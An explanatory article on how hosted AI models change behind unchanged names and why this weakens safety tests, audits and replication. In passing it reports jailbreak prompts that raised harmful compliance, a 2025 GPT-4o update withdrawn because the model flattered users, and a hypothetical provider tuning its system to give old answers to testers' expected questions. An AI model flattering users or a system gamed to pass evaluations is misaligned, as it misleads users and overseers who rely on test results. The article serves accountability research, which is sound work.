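# AI models that change under an unchanged name: effects on safety testing and accountability

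## What a model name refers to

A hosted AI model runs on a company's servers, and users request it by name over the internet. The company can change the system without changing its name. A safety test from March may then describe a system that no longer exists in October, and after an accident, it may be impossible for anyone outside the company to tell which version was in use.

Most requests to a model involve four parties. The *developer* trained the model, the *host* runs it on its servers, the *deployer* builds it into a product, and the *user* types the question. One company can fill several of these roles. OpenAI, for example, trains the models in ChatGPT, runs them and sells the product. Different companies can also fill them. Anthropic trained Claude Fable 5.1, and Amazon's cloud company AWS offers it under the name `anthropic.claude-fable-5-1` (AWS, *Claude Fable 5.1*). A third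 company may then build a product on AWS's offering without dealing with Anthropic. A *provider* is whichever company offers the model under a name, whether it trained the model or only hosts it.

### The path of one request

Suppose a customer asks the assistant in a pharmacy chain's phone app whether she can take ibuprofen with her blood-pressure tablets. The app sends her question to the model provider's API, the interface through which one program calls another. The request includes a *model identifier*, a short string that names the model the pharmacy wants to use.

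An *alias* is an identifier, such as OpenAI's `chat-latest`, that the provider may point at a newer model without changing the name. According to OpenAI's documentation page, *Chat Latest*, the name points to the Instant model currently used in ChatGPT, and OpenAI will regularly update the underlying model. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a first release on May 5 and new versions on May 28, June 24 and August 6; OpenAI switched the model again on October 7. The rule for what the name tracks has also changed, from the latest Instant model in June to the latest model for paying subscribers in August. OpenAI advises customers to use other models for production work.

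A *snapshot* is a version that the provider promises not to change. Some snapshots have a date in their name, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`, but a name without a date can also refer to a snapshot. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias for the most recent dated snapshot, whereas `claude-sonnet-4-6` is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic dropped the dates with that generation. Google's "stable" models "usually don't change", but Google replaces the model behind `gemini-flash-latest` at every new release, after two weeks' notice by email. A customer who wants to know whether the model behind a name can change has to look up the provider's rules for that generation of models.

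The request may next pass through a *router*, software that decides which model or which host answers. OpenRouter sells access to many hosts through one API. According to its *Provider Routing*, its router compares the hosts that offer the requested model by real cost, speed and reliability, then picks one at random, favouring better hosts. If the request fails, it goes to one of the remaining hosts. Two customers who send the same model name in the same minute can therefore reach different companies' machines. Other routers choose between models. *Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026), a survey of vendors' documentation, describes services from Amazon and Microsoft that analyse each prompt and pick a model to suit it, weighing quality against cost.

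The host supplies the hardware and the serving software and can change both. In February 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 run about 40% faster and said the weights had not changed. A repair can affect more than speed. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a fault in how both models encoded images. It kept both names and advised customers who send images to rerun their evaluations.

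Software places a *system prompt* before the customer's question. This is a set of standing instructions that the user normally does not see. The pharmacy writes its own, perhaps telling the model to answer only from approved leaflets and to send doubtful cases to a pharmacist. In a developer's own chatbot, the developer writes the instructions; Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* links to the system prompt for its website and apps. The software also inserts any leaflets or web pages it fetches for the question at the same point. Anyone with the right access can edit this text in minutes without changing the model.

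Strictly speaking, a model is a set of *weights*, billions of numbers fixed by training that turn the text so far into a score for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Developers save the weights many times during and after training. Each saved state is a *checkpoint*, and most checkpoints never get a public name. A host can also run a *quantised copy*, whose weights are rounded to lower numerical precision to save space. Seventy billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each but only 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. OpenRouter lets customers filter hosts by precision and warns that quantised models may do worse on certain prompts. Unless a customer sets that filter, hosts running at any precision are eligible, including those whose precision is listed as "unknown".

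Then comes *sampling*, the step that turns scores into words. If token *i* has the score *z<sub>i</sub>*, its probability is

*p<sub>i</sub>* = exp(*z<sub>i</sub>*/*T*) / Σ<sub>*j*</sub> exp(*z<sub>j</sub>*/*T*),

where *T* is a setting called the temperature. With only two candidates, scored 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at *T* = 1 and 88% at *T* = 0.5. The software draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again. A provider that lowers its default temperature gets more uniform answers from the same weights.

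A *safety filter* may check the request or the answer and block it. The filter is usually a classifier, a model separate from the one that answers. Anthropic runs such classifiers on Claude Fable 5, and a deployer can have another Claude model answer when they block something. For Claude Fable 5.1, AWS lists Claude Opus 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 as valid substitutes. If the pharmacy has turned this option on, its customer may get an answer from a different model than the one the app requested.

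The *served system* is everything that produces the answer: weights, precision, system prompt, filters, sampling settings, serving software and routing. A snapshot fixes only part of this system. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier, but it allows for changes in the router, the safety classifiers and the sampling logic. It says an update to these surrounding components is the most likely cause when a stable model starts to behave differently. Anthropic describes the resulting differences as minor, and for the ibuprofen question they probably are. But on dangerous requests, the difference that matters is whether the system answers or refuses, and a new classifier can change that in either direction.

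### Three layers of change

Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, sort such changes into three layers.

At the *model* layer, the weights differ. The developer may have trained the model further, or the provider may have replaced it with a quantised copy, which stores the weights less precisely. The developer may also have used distillation, training a smaller model to imitate the larger one and serving the smaller one instead. Quantised and distilled models cost less to run. Further training is usually meant to correct faults or add skills, but it can also introduce faults. OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update to GPT-4o within days because the model had begun to flatter its users.

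The *system* layer includes prompts, classifiers, routing, tools such as web search, retrieved documents, and the amount of computation each request may use. Providers often make safety fixes at this layer because they can do so quickly. When someone publishes a new way to get past a model's refusals, the provider can adjust a classifier long before it could retrain the model. Providers also change this layer to manage capacity. Schmalbach notes that OpenAI may move some requests from its faster, more expensive service tier to the standard one when a customer's traffic rises too quickly, and that Google recommends its global endpoint for availability, although customers who use it cannot control which region processes a request.

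*Surface*-layer changes are changes to the product through which people reach the model. A chatbot and an API can share a family name but behave differently, because the chatbot serves the general public and has its own instructions and release schedule. In 2023, when users suspected that OpenAI's models were getting worse, Logan Kilpatrick of OpenAI replied that "the models are static" in the API. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that Kilpatrick had not mentioned ChatGPT in his reply, and said he suspected it was updated much more often.

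Abraham and Bucknall also place switching models mid-session in the surface layer. A similar switch can happen between hosts. OpenRouter keeps a conversation with one host only while that host still holds the earlier text in its cache, a temporary store that makes follow-up questions cheaper. A customer who returns after a long break may continue the same conversation on another company's servers, possibly at a different precision. The layers overlap here because a routing rule produces the effect the user sees.

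Few people would want a provider to freeze all of this, because a system that cannot be changed keeps its known faults as well as its tested strengths. The problem is changes that outsiders cannot trace. Abraham and Bucknall call a change in behaviour a *silent update* when no disclosure ties it to a specific named version and an effective date. An update can therefore leave a model's name unchanged without being silent. OpenAI's image fix kept the names of both models, but the company published the date, the models affected and the nature of the fault. The entries for `chat-latest` are harder to classify because they give dates, but the October entry does not identify the new version.

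### Why one changed answer proves little

Suppose the pharmacy's customer asks the same question the next day and gets different advice. This can happen even if nothing has changed, because the software draws its tokens at random each time, and one early difference can change the rest of the answer.

An unchanged system can give different answers to the same request. If it refuses a certain harmful request 95% of the time, a tester who asks once on Monday and once on Tuesday has a 9.5% chance (2 × 0.95 × 0.05) of seeing one refusal and one compliance. A tester who asks twenty times has about a 64% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>) of seeing at least one compliance. Both figures assume that the answers are independent. To show that the system has changed, a tester needs many answers from before and after the suspected change, and a difference larger than chance would produce.

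Turning off the randomness makes a model's answers more repeatable, but not completely. At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score, and a *seed*, a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, makes sampling repeatable in principle. The scores can still shift slightly because computers round after each step of a long sum, so the order of the steps affects the result. In arithmetic with three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each result is rounded down, but 0.4 + 0.4 gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 gives 101. Servers handle requests in batches to save time, and the order of addition can change with the type of chip or the size of the batch, which depends on how many other users are sending requests at that moment. The shift is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens have nearly equal scores it can swap their ranks, and the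 answers diverge from that point.

Some providers do not offer these controls. For example, OpenAI accepts no custom temperature for GPT-6 Astra and does not return its token probabilities. Where the controls exist, Abraham and Bucknall note that temperature 0 or a seed can reduce variation within a fixed snapshot but does not guarantee that the same snapshot is still in service. An identical answer is also weak evidence that the system is unchanged, because a changed system may well give the old answer to an easy question.

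### What a pre-release safety test covers

Before a release, the developer's staff, outside contractors or a government body such as the UK's AI Security Institute examine the new model. They send it fixed sets of harmful requests and measure the share it carries out (the *harmful compliance rate*), and experts probe it by hand for dangerous abilities, such as real help with a biological weapon. The developer usually publishes the results in a *system card*, its safety document for the release. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) gives the order of events as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. Because today's large models stay frozen and do not learn from their conversations with users, evaluators can expect the model they test to be the one that ships, and on this account their findings hold until the next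 update.

The report describes only how a certain checkpoint performed on these tests with certain prompts, settings and filters (or with the filters off, if the testers wanted to see what the weights alone can do). The pharmacy wants to know how the system behind its identifier will treat its customers this week. To rely on the report for that, it has to assume that the two systems match in every respect that affects the results. Frozen weights guarantee one part of that match, and only if the weights in service are the ones the evaluators tested.

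## Whether published safety tests can be tied to the model being served

Owners of ordinary software can usually check whether a safety finding applies to their copy. Public notices of security flaws list the affected versions, which owners can compare with their own. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, argue that hosted AI models don't allow this comparison, although evaluators, auditors and lawmakers act as if they did.

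### Names that stay fixed and names that move

Ristea and Mavroudis begin with a mapping. Let *I* be the set of identifiers and *S* the set of system configurations, where a configuration is a complete served system, down to the hardware. A *resolution* is a function

*r*: *I* → *S* ∪ {⊥}

that takes each identifier to the configuration it leads to. The symbol ⊥ means that the identifier leads nowhere, for example because the provider has retired the model. With a hosted model, the outcome can also depend on who sends the request, when and from where, so they write *r*(*i*; *c*) for the configuration that identifier *i* reaches in circumstances *c*.

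The resolution is stable for *i* over a context *C* if *r*(*i*; *c*) is the same configuration for every *c* in *C*. The context can be a period, a country, a group of users or a combination of these. *Referential stability* is a property of the identifier, the resolution and the context together, so the same name may be stable over a week but not over a year.

A file hash is a number that software computes from a file's contents, using a procedure that in practice never gives two different files the same number. Anyone who has the file can repeat the calculation, and the result won't match if even one character has changed. A hash printed in an audit report therefore identifies the audited file regardless of when or where someone checks it.

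Git, which most programmers use to track changes to their code, has both fixed and moving names. It identifies every saved version, or commit, by a fixed hash. A *branch* such as `main` is a label that moves to the newest commit whenever a programmer adds one, so a reviewer who approved `main` on Monday may find different code under that name on Friday. A *tag* such as `v1.4.2` marks a release. By convention it stays on the same commit, but someone with the right access can move or delete it.

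A model alias works like a Git branch, which can move to a newer version under the same name. A snapshot is closer to a Git tag, which stays fixed only as long as its maintainer keeps a promise not to move it. Git users can check whether a tag has moved by comparing the commit it points to with an earlier record. A model's users can't make that check, because they see only the answers and whatever version string the provider returns. A snapshot also leaves out the filters and routing, whereas a tag covers all the code in a release.

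Ristea and Mavroudis call a safety claim *bound* if its identifier leads to a system and is stable over the context in which people mean to use the claim, and *unbound* otherwise. Whether a claim is bound therefore depends on its intended use. OpenAI replaced the first model behind `chat-latest` on May 28, 2026, so a claim based on a May 10 test was unbound for a decision in July. It could have been bound for a decision on May 20, provided OpenAI changed nothing else between the test and the decision.

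The statement "this model refuses 95% of these requests" contains two claims. The first is that somebody tested a configuration and measured this rate. The second is that requests sent under the model's name now reach that configuration. More prompts, better graders and a longer report can strengthen the first claim but not the second.

### Repeating a test, relying on an audit, changing hosts

Unstable names cause trouble whenever someone wants to reuse a result, and Ristea and Mavroudis work through three such cases.

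Suppose a research group reports that a model gives in to a certain jailbreak, a prompt designed to get past its refusals. A second group sends the same prompt to a model with the same name and gets a refusal. The second group can't tell whether the first made a mistake, used a different method, or tested a system that the provider has since changed, perhaps to fix the fault after reading the first group's paper. The original finding may be correct about a system that nobody can access any more. Ristea and Mavroudis consider this most serious for research on cyberattacks, biological weapons and mental health, where independent replication is a central safeguard.

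*ICML Should Treat Hosted LLM APIs as Versioned Dependencies*, a 2026 position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes a partial remedy. Researchers whose main results depend on a hosted model would publish a small set of probes with their paper, such as a request the model should refuse or one it should answer in a fixed format. A second group could run the probes before trying to replicate the study. If the answers differed, the group would have reason to suspect that the system had changed, while matching answers would make a change a less likely explanation for a large discrepancy without ruling it out.

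The second case is an audit meant to stay valid for some time. An auditor certifies a model, and months later a regulator wants to know whether the model in service is the certified one. The same question arises on release day if the auditor tested a pre-release version. If the model's name doesn't show which version is in service, the auditor can either repeat the audit at fixed intervals, whether or not anything has changed, or treat every answer as possibly coming from an uncertified system. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026), a study of software that estimates a speaker's age, recommends scheduled retests and says every compliance claim should name the endpoint (the address the tester sent requests to) and the date of the test.

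An audited model may no longer be available a year later. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested four models for bias in September 2025 and checked them again a year later. Google had shut down one and Mistral had retired another. DeepSeek's model was no longer available through the service Facchini had used, and only OpenAI's `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` was still available under its old name. The providers' documents promised between zero and six months' notice, but in both cases where the promise could be checked, the provider had not kept it. New York City, by comparison, accepts a bias audit of hiring software as evidence for up to a year.

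In the third case, a customer reads a test of the developer's own service but uses the model through another company, often because she already has a contract there. That company may run the model in a different configuration. If the weights are public, she can download them and check their hash, but that doesn't show which file the host has loaded. Two services can also return the same version string and behave differently. *The name is not the model*, a June 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, tested a Gemini model by sending harmful requests through two routes that returned the same dated string. On 25 of 99 requests, one route complied and the other refused, and the same route complied each time.

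Ristea and Mavroudis treat routine maintenance, which involves no bad faith, as the normal case, but they also consider a provider that changes its system and then tunes it to give the old answers to the questions it expects testers to ask. An outsider who can only send prompts may never notice the change.

### How much change a test result can survive

An unbound claim can still be true, as Ristea and Mavroudis acknowledge, and Facchini's results are a good example. The models played a venture-capital investor who reads a startup's pitch and decides whether to invest and how much. The pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied across 216 profiles. Facchini sent each profile 25 times, for a total of 5,400 requests per model and date. In September 2025, `gpt-4.1-2025-04-14` gave more money to founders from universities such as Harvard and Oxford. A year later, with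 byte-identical prompts, it still did, but the advantage had shrunk to about four fifths of what it had been.

Every other model that Facchini tested with that pitch, on any date, also favoured the elite universities. The finding that models of this kind prefer elite graduates therefore still held after most of the models that first supported it were gone, although the number measured for one model went out of date. Facchini attributes this to a preference shared by a whole class of models, probably because developers train them on similar data, whereas an audit is evidence about one model. The study cannot identify what changed behind OpenAI's name. Facchini did not record the version string that the API returned in 2025, so the evidence for which model was tested then is the code used to collect the data.

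Some safety claims may also remain true when a model changes. If all of a developer's models refuse to help build a bomb, their successors probably will too. An exact refusal rate, or resistance to a particular jailbreak, is less likely to persist because it may depend on a filter rather than the model's weights.

The configuration can also change while the behaviour stays the same. Ristea and Mavroudis count hardware and serving software as part of the configuration. Read literally, their definition means that replacing a chip invalidates every earlier safety test. They soften this by writing that a resolution fails when a name leads to "materially different" configurations, but they do not explain how to judge whether a difference is material. When they examine OpenAI's models, they treat any change in `system_fingerprint`, a code returned with each answer, as a sign of instability. By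 that standard, none of the six model names they examined was stable, including dated snapshots, and probably no large commercial service would pass.

A more reasonable standard would start from the claim and ask how much its subject can change before the claim stops being useful. *RADE* (2026), a framework for deploying language models safely, contains a simple measure for this. Let *g<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) be the type of outcome that version *t* gives for request *x*, such as an answer or a refusal. The drift between two versions is

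*D* = Pr[*g<sub>t</sub>*(*x*) ≠ *g<sub>t+1</sub>*(*x*)],

the share of requests for which the outcome differs. In *RADE*, a value above zero is a reason to inspect those requests and does not count as a failure, since the new outcome may be the better one. The measure misses changes within an outcome type, for instance when both versions answer a medical question but only the older one answers it correctly.

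Comparing versions request by request can reveal changes that don't show up in an overall rate. If the old and new versions each comply with 50 of 1,000 harmful requests, both have a harmful compliance rate of 5%. But if the update fixed 20 old failures and introduced 20 new ones, *D* is 4%, and some of the new failures may be worse than those they replaced. *SURE*, by Han, Jung and Lee, proposes a release check based on this kind of comparison. The check runs both versions on a frozen set of safety tests and returns one of three results: release the update, block it or pass it to a person.

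Chance also contributes to *D*. In the LessWrong experiment, the route through OpenRouter complied with 57 of 100 harmful requests on both June 11 and June 14, but 36 of the decisions had flipped. The experiment sampled at temperature 1, so a tester would first need to know how often the same system's decisions flip between runs.

The tolerance also determines how many requests the tester needs. If two versions each have a compliance rate of about 5%, measuring the difference between them to within *m* either way, with 95% confidence, takes roughly

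*n* = 1.96² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / *m*²

requests to each version, assuming the answers are independent. For a margin of three percentage points, that is about 400 requests. One point takes about 3,650. This is affordable for common failures, but a claim about the most dangerous requests, where a single detailed answer could do great harm, would need a far smaller margin and far more tests.

Good results from an old version of a model are no substitute for testing the new one. *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, a 2026 ICML paper, proves that tests of a model's visible answers cannot reliably determine whether the model will stay aligned after an update. Two models may pass the same tests today and behave differently once the developer has trained both a little further. This supports treating changes differently according to what they affect. After a change of hardware or serving software, a short comparison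 on fixed prompts would probably be enough to keep relying on an earlier test. New weights, a new system prompt or a new safety filter would call for rerunning the affected safety tests in full. A customer can apply this rule only if the provider tells her which kind of change it has made.

### What nine developers publish

In August 2026, Abraham and Bucknall published the *Silent Updates Scorecard*, which measures how much providers disclose after release. It scores nine developers that sell access to their own models (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21) on 29 questions. These cover matters such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and the link between safety evaluations and the models in service. It also scores seven hosts on four separate questions.

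One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access. The evidence has more than 270 entries, including archived web pages that fill gaps where documents had changed. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score but did not rescore the providers, so there is no measure of how closely two raters would have agreed. Where all nine developers scored zero on a question, Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for a counterexample.

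| What an outsider can find | Developers (of nine) |
|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 |
| A public changelog | 8 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 |
| Documentation of an identifier that customers can pin to one version | 5 |
| A central list of the snapshot behind each alias | 2 |
| A safety report that names the tested snapshot | 1 (in part) |
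| A way to link an API answer to the evaluation of the system that gave it | 0 |
| A content policy tied to a particular model version | 0 |

The paper gives two figures for how many of the nine developers have changelogs that describe changes in the behaviour of existing versions. The figure is four in the text and three in the score printed beside it, so fewer than half do in either case.

Developers scored an average of 16.4 points, out of a maximum of 37 for companies to which every question applies. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. These totals are a poor guide to whether a safety test describes the model being served, because they also include points for other things, such as how much notice a company gives before retiring a model. Neither OpenAI nor Cohere, the two highest scorers, named the exact version it had tested. Anthropic, in third place, came closest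 to doing so.

Anthropic states in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot, which customers can request by name. Abraham and Bucknall count this as a partial success because some of the results on dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a sensible way to estimate the worst case, but those scores may not describe the model that customers use.

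The zero for linking answers to evaluations looks more or less serious depending on how one reads the criterion. In the appendix, the criterion is whether public information allows an outsider to map the deployed model to a published evaluation. Anthropic arguably meets this, because the API returns a name and the system card for that name describes tests of the final snapshot. In the main text, Abraham and Bucknall also require a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind the answer match those the evaluators tested. Nobody offers this, since the name in the API's response is itself only a statement by the provider. The zero is best understood as a lack of proof, because in at least one case an outsider has a reasonably clear statement to go on but has to trust it.

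A company can publish extensive safety results without making clear which served model they describe, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Its forty-page system card gives safety scores by category for several variants, which it calls `gpt-5-thinking` and `gpt-5-main`. In the API, however, customers request snapshots such as `gpt-5-2025-08-07`. The card does not state which snapshot each set of results belongs to, so an auditor who has an answer from the API cannot look up the scores for the system that produced it. She might guess that the card describes the snapshot dated August 7, 2025, the day OpenAI released GPT-5. If the card had named the snapshot, she would not have to guess, although she would still have to take OpenAI's word for it.

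Abraham and Bucknall see a further gap in OpenAI's usage policies, which cover the whole service, so an outsider cannot tell which revision applied to the system under test. The zero for version-specific policies seems weaker evidence of a problem than the missing link between snapshots and scores, because a usage policy sets out what customers may do with a model, and changing it need not alter how the model responds.

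DeepSeek's alias `deepseek-chat` has been available since May 2024, and Abraham and Bucknall found ten documented releases behind it over nineteen months. DeepSeek kept the old name so that customers' software would go on working. Its release notes record the changes, so these were not silent updates by Abraham and Bucknall's definition. A customer who reads the notes can work out which release was in service on a given day. But a safety report that mentions only `deepseek-chat` and gives no test date could refer to any of the ten.

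The chatbots are harder to trace than the APIs. Seven of the nine developers also run a chatbot, and none of them discloses which dated snapshot it uses at a given time. Only Mistral lists chatbot changes in its developer changelog. A regulator who sees a chatbot give a dangerous answer therefore cannot infer that a product built on the same company's API would do the same.

### When another company hosts the model

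Abraham and Bucknall found that the same model differs between hosts in several ways, including content filters and numerical precision. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a default filter that OpenAI's own API does not have, so testers should not assume that a harmful compliance rate measured on one service applies to the other. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open-weight model `gpt-oss-120b` in a compressed format called MXFP4, while Groq serves the same model without stating its precision. Together AI is the only one of the seven hosts that publishes this information for each model, which shows that publishing it is feasible. Replicate identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents.

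Hosts also keep models for different lengths of time. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on April 20, 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it until September 10, 143 days longer. Cohere's `command-r-03-2024` stayed on Bedrock for eleven months after Cohere withdrew it. Abraham and Bucknall list these cases among the differences in served behaviour, but a later retirement date does not show that the answers differed. It could even help an auditor repeat an old test, if she could establish that the remaining copy has the same configuration.

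*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 ICML paper, reports a similar result from another audit, which covers the public documentation of seven developers and six hosts. Its criterion requires an exact version of the tested model, an identifier of the served version that is visible through the API, and an account of which changes lead the provider to repeat its tests or narrow its earlier claims. None of the thirteen companies meets all three requirements. Both audits rely on public documentation, so their agreement makes a misreading of the documents less likely but adds no evidence about what the companies actually serve.

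*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* also reports four small experiments on live systems, and behaviour varied in all four. One examined models that steer a user away from a harmful request without refusing it, which a test that counts only refusals would miss. Another compared endpoints for DeepSeek V3, and a third compared languages within a single deployment. In the fourth, the researchers repeated prompts over 30 days with settings meant to remove randomness.

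Only the comparisons between endpoints and over time bear directly on whether a name leads to the same system. The language result limits how far a test in English applies even without an update, because one model can easily behave differently in two languages. Variation over time does not establish that the model was updated, because server load can alter answers even with randomness turned off. The paper acknowledges that an outsider cannot trace the variations to a cause, since the provider has not publicly tied the deployed system to a tested one.

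### A broader measure of openness

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), part of an annual assessment by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scored thirteen companies on 100 indicators covering topics from training data to energy use. Several indicators concern changes after release: whether the company discloses a protocol for versioning and retiring models, publishes a changelog, and states the precision of the models it serves through its main channels.

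The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The list of companies and the indicators both changed, so the fall does not measure a decline in openness alone. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's website, describes the new indicators as setting a higher standard. Wan and colleagues did find cases in which a company had stopped disclosing information. In 2024, for example, AI21 published the computing power and energy used to train its model, but in 2025 it did not.

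Abraham and Bucknall cite the Index as evidence that disclosure after deployment is especially weak. Wan and colleagues found that the most opaque areas included how people use the models and the economic effects of that use. A company could be secretive about these and still announce changes to its models. Companies also get credit in the Index for publishing a versioning protocol or a changelog, whereas the scorecard includes questions about whether an outsider can connect the published information to the system in use. The Index therefore gives only indirect support to the claim that safety tests have become disconnected from the models they describe.

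### Contracts that restrict outside testing

If providers do not tie their published safety tests to the model they serve, outsiders could test that model themselves and compare their results with the safety report, but contract terms may discourage them. Abraham and Bucknall found restrictions in the terms of six of the nine developers. Cohere forbids use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI prohibit using their services to build competing products, and a company could try to apply such a clause to benchmarking. Together AI, the host most open about precision, also prohibits benchmarking.

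The six developers' restrictions differ more than a combined count suggests. Cohere's clause names the activity, while the other five developers would have to argue that a safety test helps a competitor. Abraham and Bucknall note that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 under such a clause, and that press reports mentioned benchmarking among the concerns. OpenAI competes directly with Anthropic, so the episode is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university.

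Academic testing continues despite the clauses. Facchini made 248,400 paid requests to models from five developers, four of them on the list of six. The greater risk is probably to researchers who cannot afford a dispute, or who withhold a critical result for fear of losing the access they need to continue. Abraham and Bucknall recommend a legal safe harbour for good-faith testing, which would remove that uncertainty. One of the Transparency Index's indicators covers whether a developer discloses its policy on legal action against outside evaluators acting in good faith.

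### What documents cannot show

A document audit measures what a company has made public. It cannot detect whether a model has changed, and a missing document is not evidence that it has. A developer might keep exact internal records of every configuration it has served and still score zero because it publishes none of them. Abraham and Bucknall present their own scores as measures of disclosure, not as findings of misconduct.

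*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in safety evaluation, warns that more documentation can reflect a company's capacity to write reports. Wan and colleagues found that companies that prepared their own transparency reports scored considerably higher than those for which the researchers had to gather the information. A large firm with a compliance department may therefore appear safer than a small one that runs the same model in the same way.

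Documents also go out of date. If a provider names the tested snapshot in its next system card, or quietly deletes a promise from a web page, the score will be wrong until someone checks again. A published link between a test and the model being served may also be false. A developer could publish a complete table of snapshots and serve something else. Another could leave its model untouched for two years without ever proving it. Distinguishing these cases requires inspecting the provider's systems, or repeatedly sending the model the same questions and comparing the answers.

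## Monitoring one service over time

Anyone with access to a model can send it the same prompts every week and compare the answers. This doesn't require the provider's cooperation, and it can reveal unannounced changes. Interpreting a difference in the answers is harder, as the dispute over an early study of OpenAI's models showed.

### GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. They gave both snapshots of each model the same tasks, at a temperature of 0.1 to keep random variation low.

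| Share of prompts on which the model... | GPT-4, March | GPT-4, June | GPT-3.5, March | GPT-3.5, June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| correctly called a number prime or composite | 84.0% | 51.1% | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| answered a sensitive question directly | 21% | 5% | 2% | 8% |
| answered it after a jailbreak prompt | 78% | 31% | 100% | 96% |
| wrote code that passed its tests as delivered | 52% | 10% | 22% | 2% |
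| wrote code that passed without the surrounding text | 52% | 70% | 46% | 48% |

The sensitive questions were 100 requests that the models were not supposed to answer, and the researchers labelled every response by hand. GPT-4 became much more cautious in three months. GPT-3.5 seems to have become slightly less cautious, but its rise from two answers to eight is close to what chance could produce.

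Chen and colleagues also measured how much an unchanged model's answers vary. They ran each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice on an opinion survey of 1,506 questions. Answers differed between the two runs on 2.8% of the questions for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot. Between the March and June snapshots, 27% of the opinions differed, so most of that difference came from changes in the model rather than variation between runs.

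*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023) argues that the study showed only a change in GPT-4's behaviour, though many readers took it as proof that the model had become less capable. A model gets its abilities from pre-training, the long and expensive first stage. Developers then shape how it responds through *fine-tuning*, which is cheaper further training on selected examples. Fine-tuning can bring out or suppress an ability.

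In the paper's first version, every number in the arithmetic test was prime. Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version of GPT-4 almost always answered "prime", while the June version almost always answered "composite", so neither was working out the answer. The fall in coding scores also had a harmless cause. The June version put formatting marks around its code, and the test rejected anything but pure code.

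Chen and colleagues later added 500 composites and scored the code again without the extra text, and the table above gives the revised results. The rescoring showed that GPT-4's coding had improved. Its accuracy on primes still fell from 84% to 51%, which seems to contradict Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that all the versions were equally bad. The choice of composites probably explains the difference. Narayanan and Kapoor used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000, where about four in five composites are divisible by 2, 3 or 5. The March version could recognise many of these easy cases. The June version called nearly every number composite and skipped the reasoning steps requested in the prompt, so its answers averaged four characters instead of 638. A different prompt might have brought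 the reasoning back.

A customer whose software stops working gains little from knowing that the model could still do the job if she rewrote her prompts, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. The distinction between ability and behaviour matters in a different way for safety, because a model that gives fewer harmful answers may still be able to give them. The June version of GPT-4 directly answered only 5% of the sensitive questions, but 31% when Chen and colleagues added a well-known jailbreak.

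The study compared two snapshots that OpenAI had labelled as different, so it shows how much successive versions can differ but not how often a provider changes a model without notice. Measuring that requires continuously testing the model served under one name, which is expensive with ordinary benchmarks. One project, DailyBench, tested five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

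### Log-probability tracking

A much cheaper method uses the log probabilities that some APIs return for the most likely candidates for each token. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that 164 of the 710 endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned these values, with between 5 and 20 per token.

In this method, the tester sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in reply. The tester records the list of log-probabilities returned with the token and ignores the token itself. These values vary slightly with server load even between identical requests, so the tester sends the request *N* times in an earlier period and *N* times in a later one (*N* = 10 in the main experiments), then averages each token's log-probability for each period. If a token is missing from one reply's list, the tester uses the lowest value on that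 list, since the token's true value cannot be higher.

The size of the change is the average absolute distance between the two sets of means:

*S* = (1/*n*) Σ<sub>*i*</sub> |*ā<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(1)</sup> − *ā<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(2)</sup>|,

where *n* is the number of different tokens seen and *ā<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(1)</sup> and *ā<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(2)</sup> are the mean log-probabilities of token *i* in the earlier and later periods.

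Suppose only two tokens ever appear. In the first week their mean log-probabilities are −0.31 and −1.31, which correspond to probabilities of about 73% and 27%. In the second week the means are −0.36 and −1.20, or about 70% and 30%. The distances are 0.05 and 0.11, so *S* = 0.08.

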